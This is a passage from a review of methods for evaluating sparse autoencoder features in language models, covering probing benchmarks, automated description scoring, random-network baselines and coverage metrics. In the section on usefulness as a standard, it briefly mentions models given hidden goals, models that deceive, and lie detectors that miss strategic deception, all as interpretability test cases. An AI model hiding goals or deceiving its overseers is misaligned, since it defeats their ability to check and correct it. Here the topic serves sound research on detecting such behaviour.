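| Contains the phrase "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, especially living rooms | Description fits |
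| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | Female individuals | Description fits |
| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Researchers and scientific authors | Description is wrong |
| Headline dates from the Obama administration | 0.782 | Strings of numbers | Possibly spurious |
| Text written by ChatGPT | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data | Possibly spurious |
| Topic of a news article | 0.990 | Mathematical or programming notation | Tracks text length |

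The latent chosen for male historical figures fires on women, so it predicts the label by not firing. The latent chosen for ChatGPT's writing fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation. It did well on held-out texts, despite having nothing to do with authorship, because the machine-written texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The latent that tracks text length was the best predictor for three different news topics.

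A high AUC and an odd description are therefore not enough to determine whether the latent or its description is wrong. In the Italian case, the latent was right and its description was wrong, while in the news case, the latent had nothing to do with the topic. Kantamneni and colleagues report that most of the highest-scoring latents were either relevant to the task or visibly spurious, but they present the cases in their table as the most interesting ones, so the table can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

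A latent can respond to a narrower range of text than its description suggests, even when the description fits. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" texts into French, the selected latent's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.640. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one. A latent described as responding to laboratory equipment scored slightly higher on the same French texts, at 0.648, but that difference is well within the noise for 300 test examples.

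A good latent can also score badly because the labels are wrong. One of the tasks uses CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that appeared to detect ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, compared with 13% for human annotators in an earlier check. Where the vote and the label disagreed, the single latent matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did.

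### Comparison with ordinary probes

If latents correspond to the concepts a model works with, they should be useful inputs to a classifier, especially when data are scarce or messy. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks by comparing SAE probes with five kinds of ordinary probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

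Their comparison imitates a practitioner who, for each task, picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on test data. They ran this once with the ordinary methods alone and once with SAE probes added. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average with as few as two training examples or with very uneven classes. In a direct comparison on training data with randomly flipped labels, the SAE probe also did not beat logistic regression, the simplest of the ordinary probes.

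An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak comparison may explain it. That study took each SAE latent's maximum across all tokens in the text, and did the same with the raw activations, for which this method works badly. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes using this maximum beat an ordinary last-token probe 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probe could also use every token, through a method that suited it, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

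These results are weaker evidence against the latents than they may seem. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so a probe on latents starts with less information than a probe on the activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. But the results do undermine the common inference that a dictionary has divided up the activations correctly because a probe on a few of its latents predicts a label well. An ordinary probe on the activations usually does at least as well, so the accuracy is mostly evidence about what the activations contain and little evidence about the quality of the division.

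### Controlling false discoveries

Some researchers want to find all the latents related to a label, not just the best one. Testing each latent separately would produce many false positives. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits these with a statistical method that gives every latent a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff.

A knockoff imitates its latent's correlations with all the other latents, but the procedure generates it without using the labels. Enkhbayar trains one classifier on the latents and knockoffs together and computes, for each latent *j*,

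*W*ⱼ = |weight on latent *j*| − |weight on its knockoff|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive values are flukes. The method selects every latent with *W* ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold *t* for which

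(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

Here *q* is the tolerated share of false discoveries, which Enkhbayar set at 10%. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and the dictionary had 32,768 latents from a small model, Pythia-70M. The method needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar first reduced the dictionary to the 512 latents with the highest average activity. The method kept 129 of them.

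Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents tested carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious. But failing the test doesn't show that a latent is noise or spurious, because the test may have been too weak to detect its contribution, or another latent may carry the same information. The test also left out more than 98% of the dictionary, including any rare latents. The 10% false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. It also depends on how accurately the knockoffs imitate the latents, and Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, although most latents are zero most of the time.

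Even a perfect version of the test would only protect against choosing latents that appear to predict the label by chance. The latent that responds to full stops does help to predict which texts ChatGPT wrote, so it could pass.

### Do the benchmarks track quality?

Developers of SAEs rely on scores like these to decide which designs are better. The standard collection is SAEBench, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations. One is k-sparse probing on five datasets, and another is a version on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Two more choose latents by their association with a label and then switch them off:

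- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example a profession classifier that has seen only male doctors. It ablates the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of four professions. It ablates the *N* latents that matter most to one of the probes and measures how much more that probe suffers than the other three.

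Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores was noise in the metric. Chanin then used that variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, if each is scored once, to distinguish the difference from noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
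| Probing, 5 datasets, *k* = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The second test followed four SAEs of different designs through training, on the assumption that a sound metric should improve as training proceeds. TPP got worse for all four with 50 or more latents ablated, though it improved with ten or fewer. SCR also got worse for all four at 50 or more, and for two of them at the usual setting of ten. Taken at face value, the worsening scores would be a reason to stop training early.

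This test also checked whether the metrics can be used to tell SAEs apart. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in a single setting, three times each. On only seven of 34 scores were the differences between the four versions clearly larger than the training noise. Four of the seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations or preserves the model's predictions. Two are the 113-task probing scores at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5. The last measures whether ablating latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. On several of the remaining scores, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs.

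For the third test, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents. Because the true features were known, Chanin could measure each SAE's quality as the average similarity between its directions and the true directions they best matched. Sparse probing tracked this quality fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved the 4,096 most common features. TPP at its usual setting had no correlation with it. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when it ablated ten latents and −0.64 when it ablated 500. Even with ten, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

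Sparse probing performs best of the label-based metrics, but the same experiment shows that it can overstate a dictionary's quality. With *k* = 16, nearly every SAE could detect a common feature with over 99% accuracy, yet the similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can reach near-perfect accuracy by combining several latents that each match the feature only roughly.

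Chanin also shuffled the directions in a real SAE's decoder, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. The score across the 113 tasks stayed at 0.881. Probing uses only the encoder's output, so it can't detect whether a latent's direction is correct, although researchers need that direction to change the model's behaviour. An SAE with random weights, tuned to be equally sparse, still scored 0.745, which someone could mistake for modest success.

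The artificial features may differ from those of a real model, and the training tests used only one language model, Gemma-2-2B. Still, Chanin's recommendation to avoid SCR and TPP is based on failures in more than one test. The 113-task metric was more reliable, which Chanin attributes mainly to its many datasets and better-tuned probes. This is a practical reason to use broader benchmarks.

### Concepts people already had

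More datasets would make the scores steadier without changing what they measure. All of these tasks on real models start with a property that someone had already labeled, such as a language, a profession or the topic of a review. With 113 tasks, at most 113 of a dictionary's 131,000 latents can be the best latent for a task, which is less than 0.1%. The score at *k* = 1 measures how well the dictionary covers a list of human concepts, and it would be the same whether the other latents were clear or obscure.

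Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the benchmarks therefore test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detecting a given concept and steering a model towards one both start with a concept the researcher supplies, and simpler methods do both well. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher hasn't specified. Their main example is a method for finding what makes people click on headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more clicks. In the study they cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

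This procedure also selects latents because they predict a label, but it includes a safeguard. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can mark which headlines contain that concept and separately test whether those headlines get more clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so the hypothesis will probably fail if the latent was unreliable or its description was wrong.

The defence has two limits when the question is how well people understand models. First, showing that headlines about protests attract clicks is evidence about readers, not about the network that supplied the latents. A claim about the network needs its own test, such as an intervention. Second, Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher didn't know in advance which concept would answer the question. The concept itself may be completely familiar, like their example of surprise, and the method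 has to put it into words before testing it. The method would still discard a latent that predicts clicks but can't be described.

### Usefulness as a standard

The results on probing contributed to a wider dispute about how to judge interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, argues for judging it by measurable tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. It came to think that this work had taught it little, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on latents cope better with unfamiliar data, as they should if latents are meaningful concepts. They mostly did not, and the team scaled back its work on SAEs, though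 it still considers them useful for discovering unexpected things.

On this view, a task is valuable because a method can fail it. The tasks need not be narrow. The team's examples include giving a model a hidden goal and asking researchers who don't know the goal to find it, and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. The team recommends that such checks avoid interpretability terms. It considers a predicted change in the model's behaviour stronger evidence than a latent having some causal effect and appearing to represent a concept.

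The team acknowledges that a task can stop tracking the real goal. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would do well on a test made of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers regularly check their own work for such failures. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable response, objects that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice a failure with no obvious signs. The full-stop latent is an example, since its score didn't reveal the problem.

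The team also thinks that networks have some legible structure, which captures the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and admits that it sees little progress on the rest. It is willing to accept strategies that ignore the messy part or only limit its effects. On this view, success on a task is evidence that partial understanding was enough for that task, but it doesn't show how much of the model remains unexplained.

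In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Gao compares the practical approach to fixing software by toggling settings until it works, and argues that without knowing why a fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback but wants it to come from stricter tests of explanations. One test replaces a network's activations with the values that written explanations predict and checks that the network performs as well as before, so an explanation that covers only the readable part would fail.

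Gao writes that the strictest metrics researchers can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so they have to use weaker ones for now. Gao thinks researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because their results will look no more impressive than older ones. One reply to the essay questions the goal of full understanding, arguing that a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Gao accepts that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit makes it worth trying.

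## Scoring features by whether a written description predicts them

Most latents in a dictionary don't match any label that anyone has collected. Researchers can still score descriptions of them, because language models write and test the descriptions. A dictionary's score is the average score of all its latents or a sample of them. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate this scoring, one from OpenAI and one from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

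### From activity to a score

OpenAI introduced its system in May 2023 and ran it on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and record each neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 excerpts that activate a neuron most, and have it write a short description of what the neuron fires on.
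3. Give GPT-4 the description and another excerpt, without the activations, and have it guess the neuron's activation at every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

This correlation is the simulation score. It is 1 if the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Most neurons fire rarely, so random excerpts often contain too little activity to test a description. OpenAI therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of random excerpts and the excerpts that activated the neuron most, and later researchers made this mixture the standard.

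The first large use of description scores made a network look hard to understand, because most of the scores were poor. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, about 0.6% of the total, and considered most of these neurons uninteresting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even on the more favourable mixture. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger networks.

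OpenAI then looked for directions in layer 10 that would be easier to describe. It started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit its description better, and repeated both steps. The average score rose to 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons, though the network had not changed. A direction adjusted to fit a description will score well whether or not the network uses it.

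OpenAI's stricter alternative, the ablation score, does take the network's output into account. It overwrites the neuron's activations with GPT-4's guesses and measures how much the output probabilities change:

score = 1 − (average change with the guesses) / (average change with a constant).

A score of 1 means the guesses can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means they are no better than the constant, which is the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

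Simulation was also too expensive for dictionaries with millions of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI replaced it with yes-or-no questions:

- In detection, a language model reads the description and several short texts, and decides which texts activate the latent anywhere.
- In fuzzing, the texts have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The false examples are texts that do activate it, but with other tokens marked.

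If the description is "the tight end position in American football", a model can pass detection by picking out texts about football, but for fuzzing it has to identify that the latent fires on "tight end" and not on "about". Across 600 latents, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection, so the scores are related but not interchangeable. EleutherAI considers simulation too lenient towards broad descriptions. If a latent fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

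Some current work omits the prediction step. For *ScopeSAE* (2026), the researchers sampled 100 latents per method from those that passed filters for activation and number of contexts. They showed GPT-4o the texts that activated each latent most and had it write a description and assign a score in the same reply. They checked GPT-4o's judgments against human annotators' judgments, but the average score still covers only the latents that passed the filters, and only their strongest activations.

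### How the choice of test texts changes the score

Suppose a language model describes a latent as responding to bread recipes, based only on the texts that activate the latent most. The description fits 95% of the texts in the strongest tenth of the latent's activations, but only 25% of those in each of the other nine tenths. It fits 2% of the texts on which the latent is inactive. The table shows how this description would do on three tests, each with 100 active and 100 inactive texts.

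| Test texts (invented numbers) | Active, predicted | Active, missed | Inactive, wrongly predicted active | Inactive, predicted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active texts from the strongest tenth; random inactive texts | 95 | 5 | 2 | 98 | 98% | 95% |
| Active texts of all strengths; random inactive texts | 32 | 68 | 2 | 98 | 94% | 32% |
| Active texts of all strengths; half of the inactive texts are bread recipes | 32 | 68 | 51 | 49 | 39% | 32% |

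Precision is the share of predicted activity that is real, and recall is the share of real activity that the description predicts. Overall accuracy is 96.5% on the first test, 65% on the second and 40.5% on the third. The description looks almost perfect in the first test. The second shows that it misses two thirds of the latent's activity, and the third shows that the latent is inactive on many bread recipes.

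Even the 94% precision depends on the latent being active on half of the test texts. If it fires on one ordinary text in 1,000, the description would produce about 20 false alarms and only 0.32 correct detections per 1,000 texts. Fewer than 2% of its predictions that the latent is active would then be correct.

Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real latents. They scored descriptions on active texts from every tenth of the activation range. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out inactive texts, but did worse on weaker activations. Descriptions written from a wider range of examples scored higher on average, although some were too broad to be informative. A test on only the strongest activations would not have shown this advantage.

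The corpus also affects which latents can get a score. In one Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 latents per layer, 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired. On a different corpus, closer to the SAE's training data, the shares fell to 15% and 1%.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested a random 300 of OpenAI's best results, the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fit each neuron's description and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and checked whether those tokens fit the description.

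Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information, but they are wrong for about a third of the words they cover and miss half of the neurons' activity. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". One described as responding to names of scientists fired on "Einstein" but not "Stephen Hawking". Among these 300 neurons, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of them had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations, but a researcher still could not have used the score to find the reliable descriptions among them.

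Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score so well. OpenAI's score came from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of the corpus does, the chance of this is

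1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*.

With "2001" in one excerpt out of 1,000, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time.

They also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into the first prompt should change the answer to 2001. The team ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing the neurons whose descriptions best matched each concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. Choosing neurons by the correlation between their activity and the relevant words worked much better. However, neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis, since the team found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

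Vague wording in the descriptions adds to the uncertainty. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions include the phrase "related to". Readers have to decide for themselves whether "pizza and related food items" covers pasta, and a vague description can count as correct on more texts than a precise one.

### Patterns that disappear on other text

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading even before anyone writes a description of them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in each of four text collections. Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences beginning with a date. On novels, the top sentences described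 people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, about the same rate as for neurons.

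Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the sentences furthest along any direction likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the kind of sentence found furthest along a direction differs from one collection to the next. A description of the Quora sentences could predict new Quora sentences well and fail on every other collection. The study covers only a few dozen neurons and directions in one early model, but testing descriptions on several kinds of text is an easy precaution.

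### Random networks with good scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a whole random network can look meaningful, as random directions can. They compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with four altered versions of each. They trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had a Llama model write descriptions and take the fuzzing test. The table gives their results for the largest network.

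| Version of the network | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Initial weights, before any training | Similar to trained | Low |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Similar to trained | Low |
| Random weights and random embeddings | Similar to trained | Low |
| Control: trained weights, new random vector at each occurrence of a token | Near chance | High |

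For the two versions with re-randomised weights, the new weights were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Scores are AUCs, as in the probing experiments, and the detection test gave similar results. SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. The control scored near chance, which shows that the test does not give every network a high score. The control lacks a consistent vector for each token, which even a completely random network has.

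A random network can pass because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of features, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This moves the features to new directions but keeps the same sparse *z*, so an SAE can try to recover the mixture. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial tests that these preserved sparse structure too, and may even increase it. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, they found a latent that fired on the word "papers" and had a correct description, so its score accurately reflected that it was legible even though the network had learned nothing.

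Token entropy is their attempt to measure what the score misses. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most and computed the share *p*ₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token *t*. The entropy is

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ.

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it stayed low because their latents continued to fire on one or a few tokens.

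Entropy isn't enough by itself either, since it was high in the control, whose latents fired on unrelated tokens. It is more useful combined with the description score. In random networks, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, but trained networks had some that still matched their descriptions. For example, one latent in layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter network fired on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

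These results undermine the step from "most latents have good descriptions" to "we understand what the network learned", because an average score can be high even when the latents only detect individual tokens. They don't show that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. A researcher could report the score next to that of a random network, or count only the well-described latents that respond to varied tokens. The second option has its own bias, because it excludes single-token features, which a trained network may also use.

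For the smallest network, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed with size. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks. That fits the trend with size, though the two studies also used different kinds of SAE. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, and suggest that useful chess concepts may be less sparse than those in language. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the dictionary instead of the network and also found similar scores, with 0.87 for dictionaries with frozen random directions and 0.90 for trained ones.

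Description scores can also be insensitive to a dictionary's quality. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE but had similar description scores. An SAE trained on only a million tokens scored clearly lower in later layers, so the metric does detect some failures.

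### What the test itself contributes

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the description pipeline are the largest source of variance in scores. The difference between an average of 0.85 from one pipeline and 0.80 from another may therefore be due more to the pipelines than to the dictionaries.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a more basic problem, that test items can be classified accurately without the descriptions. The researchers wrote a rule that looks only at how the items are built. On stored test data for 500 random latents, it distinguished true from false items with a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838, and guessing gives 0.5. On some of the data, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979. One likely reason is that researchers cut each excerpt around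 the token that activates the latent, so the position of a mark can reveal the answer.

This shows that a scorer could get a high score without using the description, but not that the language models did so. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, the noise control scored near chance, which suggests that their scorer gained little from such cues. In the October study, one scorer's results did change with how the excerpts were cut. The ranking of latents was fairly similar with and without the cue (rank correlation 0.73), and the researchers don't conclude that published rankings are wrong. They object to treating the level of a score as a measure of how good the descriptions are.

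### Concepts and tokens

A latent in a trained network can track a token even though its description names a concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt looked for such mismatches using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and descriptions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They tested the latents on short texts and recorded what activated them.

| Description (shortened) | What activated the latent |
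|---|---|
| References to coffee | The token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The token "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| Discussions of climate change | More than 96% of all tokens |

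Suppressing the first latent confirmed that it tracks the token. When the model then continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

A description score would probably catch the climate latent, because almost every text activates it. The coffee latent is harder to catch, because if 98 of every 100 texts that activate it are about coffee, the wrong description still predicts 98% of its activity. As with "2001", the test has to include the rare case that distinguishes the two explanations, and random sampling usually misses it.

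Two latents with the same description can also behave differently. Three Llama latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, were all described as "references to coffee", but they differed in what activated them and in how they changed the output. In layer 18, five latents had different coffee-related descriptions, such as "cafés and coffee culture". The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each description, but most of the latents did not respond most strongly to their own set, so differences between the descriptions did not reliably match differences in what activated the latents.

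The researchers chose these latents as examples, so the results don't measure how often descriptions are wrong. Other latents passed the same checks, including ones for regret and sadness, for phrases such as "would have", and for coffee in English, German and Japanese. The examples show that a plausible description needs testing on cases chosen to disprove it, especially if a safety decision depends on it.

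### Scoring without descriptions

When a description fails to predict a latent's activations, the latent may be hard to interpret or the description may be poor. Describing latents by their effects on the output can improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose instead evaluate latents without using descriptions. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it, even if the person can't say why.

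In intruder detection, a person or language model sees five short texts. Four activate the latent with similar strength, and the evaluator has to find the one that does not activate it at all. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Because the four texts can come from any part of the activation range, the test also covers weak activations.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were usually slightly lower, so it tended to understate how interpretable the latents were to people. A version that used numerical measures of text similarity needed less compute but agreed less well with the human scores (a correlation of 0.48).

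Errors in the descriptions don't affect this test, and latents that people can recognise but not put into words can still score well. It probably doesn't solve the problem of random networks, because four texts with "papers" highlighted are easy to tell from a fifth without it, whether or not the network has learned anything. Recognising when a latent is active is also easier than predicting its activity well enough to replace it with the prediction. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier attempt to run a network on predicted latent activations, which had mostly negative results.

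Researchers working on image models had already built a score that doesn't use descriptions. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) showed a program images that strongly or weakly activate a unit and had it match two new images to the right group by visual similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum that noise in the human data allowed. The program also picked out units that people then found unusually easy or hard to interpret. The team used this method to compare more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that models with better classification performance tended to have less interpretable units. But all the images came from the extremes of each unit's activity, so a high score provides little information about the range in between.

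### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Another fix is to replace the generated descriptions with human annotations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds annotated with attributes, such as a striped belly, and photographs of everyday scenes annotated with objects. They trained SAEs on two vision models. For each concept, they searched for the latent, or combination of up to three latents, whose activity best matched the annotations. The score is the average F1 of these matches. When comparing dictionaries of different sizes, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE to correct for chance matches.

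They then tested the matches on edited images. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted and everything else stays the same. In another, an umbrella disappears from a scene. The latents matched to a concept should turn on when an edit adds that concept and off when an edit removes it.

Both scores fell clearly when the team replaced the trained SAEs with untrained ones or with random activations, and the score on edited images dropped almost to zero. None of the three existing metrics they tried passed these checks consistently, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. These checks are weaker than Heap and colleagues' because Klotz and colleagues randomised the SAE or its activations but did not train an SAE on a random vision model, the equivalent of the case where the fuzzing test failed.

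The edited images were needed because matching alone could be misleading. With one type of SAE, matches on the bird photographs improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained latents that correlated better with the annotations but were less likely to respond when the attribute itself changed.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can only be as good as the annotations. The annotations also limit what the scores cover, as the choice of tasks does in sparse probing. The bird photographs have 312 annotated attributes, so with three latents for each, the method can match at most 936 of the 4,096 latents in the largest dictionary. The other latents, more than three quarters of the dictionary, would not affect the score.

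## Estimating how much of a model a dictionary captures

The scores described so far cover only the latents in a dictionary, not the features it missed. Researchers use three kinds of measure to judge how much a dictionary captures, and each is a fraction of a different total.

### What the coverage figures count

Explained variance compares the activations *h* with the dictionary's reconstruction *ĥ*:

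explained variance = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − E[*h*]‖²

Here E is an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no closer to *h* than the average activation vector scores 0.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and compute its loss *L*, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. They compare this with the loss of the intact model and the loss after overwriting the layer with zeros:

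loss recovered = 1 − (*L*(reconstruction) − *L*(intact)) / (*L*(zeros) − *L*(intact))

Replacing activations with zeros usually ruins the model's predictions, so a reconstruction can easily score well by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 12 with zeros, and 2.3 with the reconstruction. The dictionary then recovers 97% of the loss, although a difference of 0.3 can separate a strong language model from a much weaker one. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an OpenAI result in which GPT-4, running on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

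To measure concept coverage, researchers list concepts that the model is known to have, such as the chemical elements, and calculate the share for which they can find a latent.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What can raise it without finding more features |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The variation in one layer's activations | Letting more latents be active at once |
| Loss recovered | The damage done by zeroing that layer | A more destructive baseline |
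| Concept coverage | A list that people wrote | Listing more common concepts |

None of these is the share of the model's features that the dictionary has found. Nobody can compute that share for a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of its features.

### Why 70% of the variance is not 70% of the features

If features switch on independently of one another, the total variance of the activations is the sum of the features' contributions. A feature that is on for a small fraction *p* of tokens, with strength *c*, contributes about *p* × E[*c*²]. One feature that is on for one token in 20 therefore contributes as much variance as 1,000 equally strong features that are each on for one token in 20,000. Doubling a feature's strength quadruples its contribution. There is some evidence that features that are easy to compute account for more of the variance in a network's activations.

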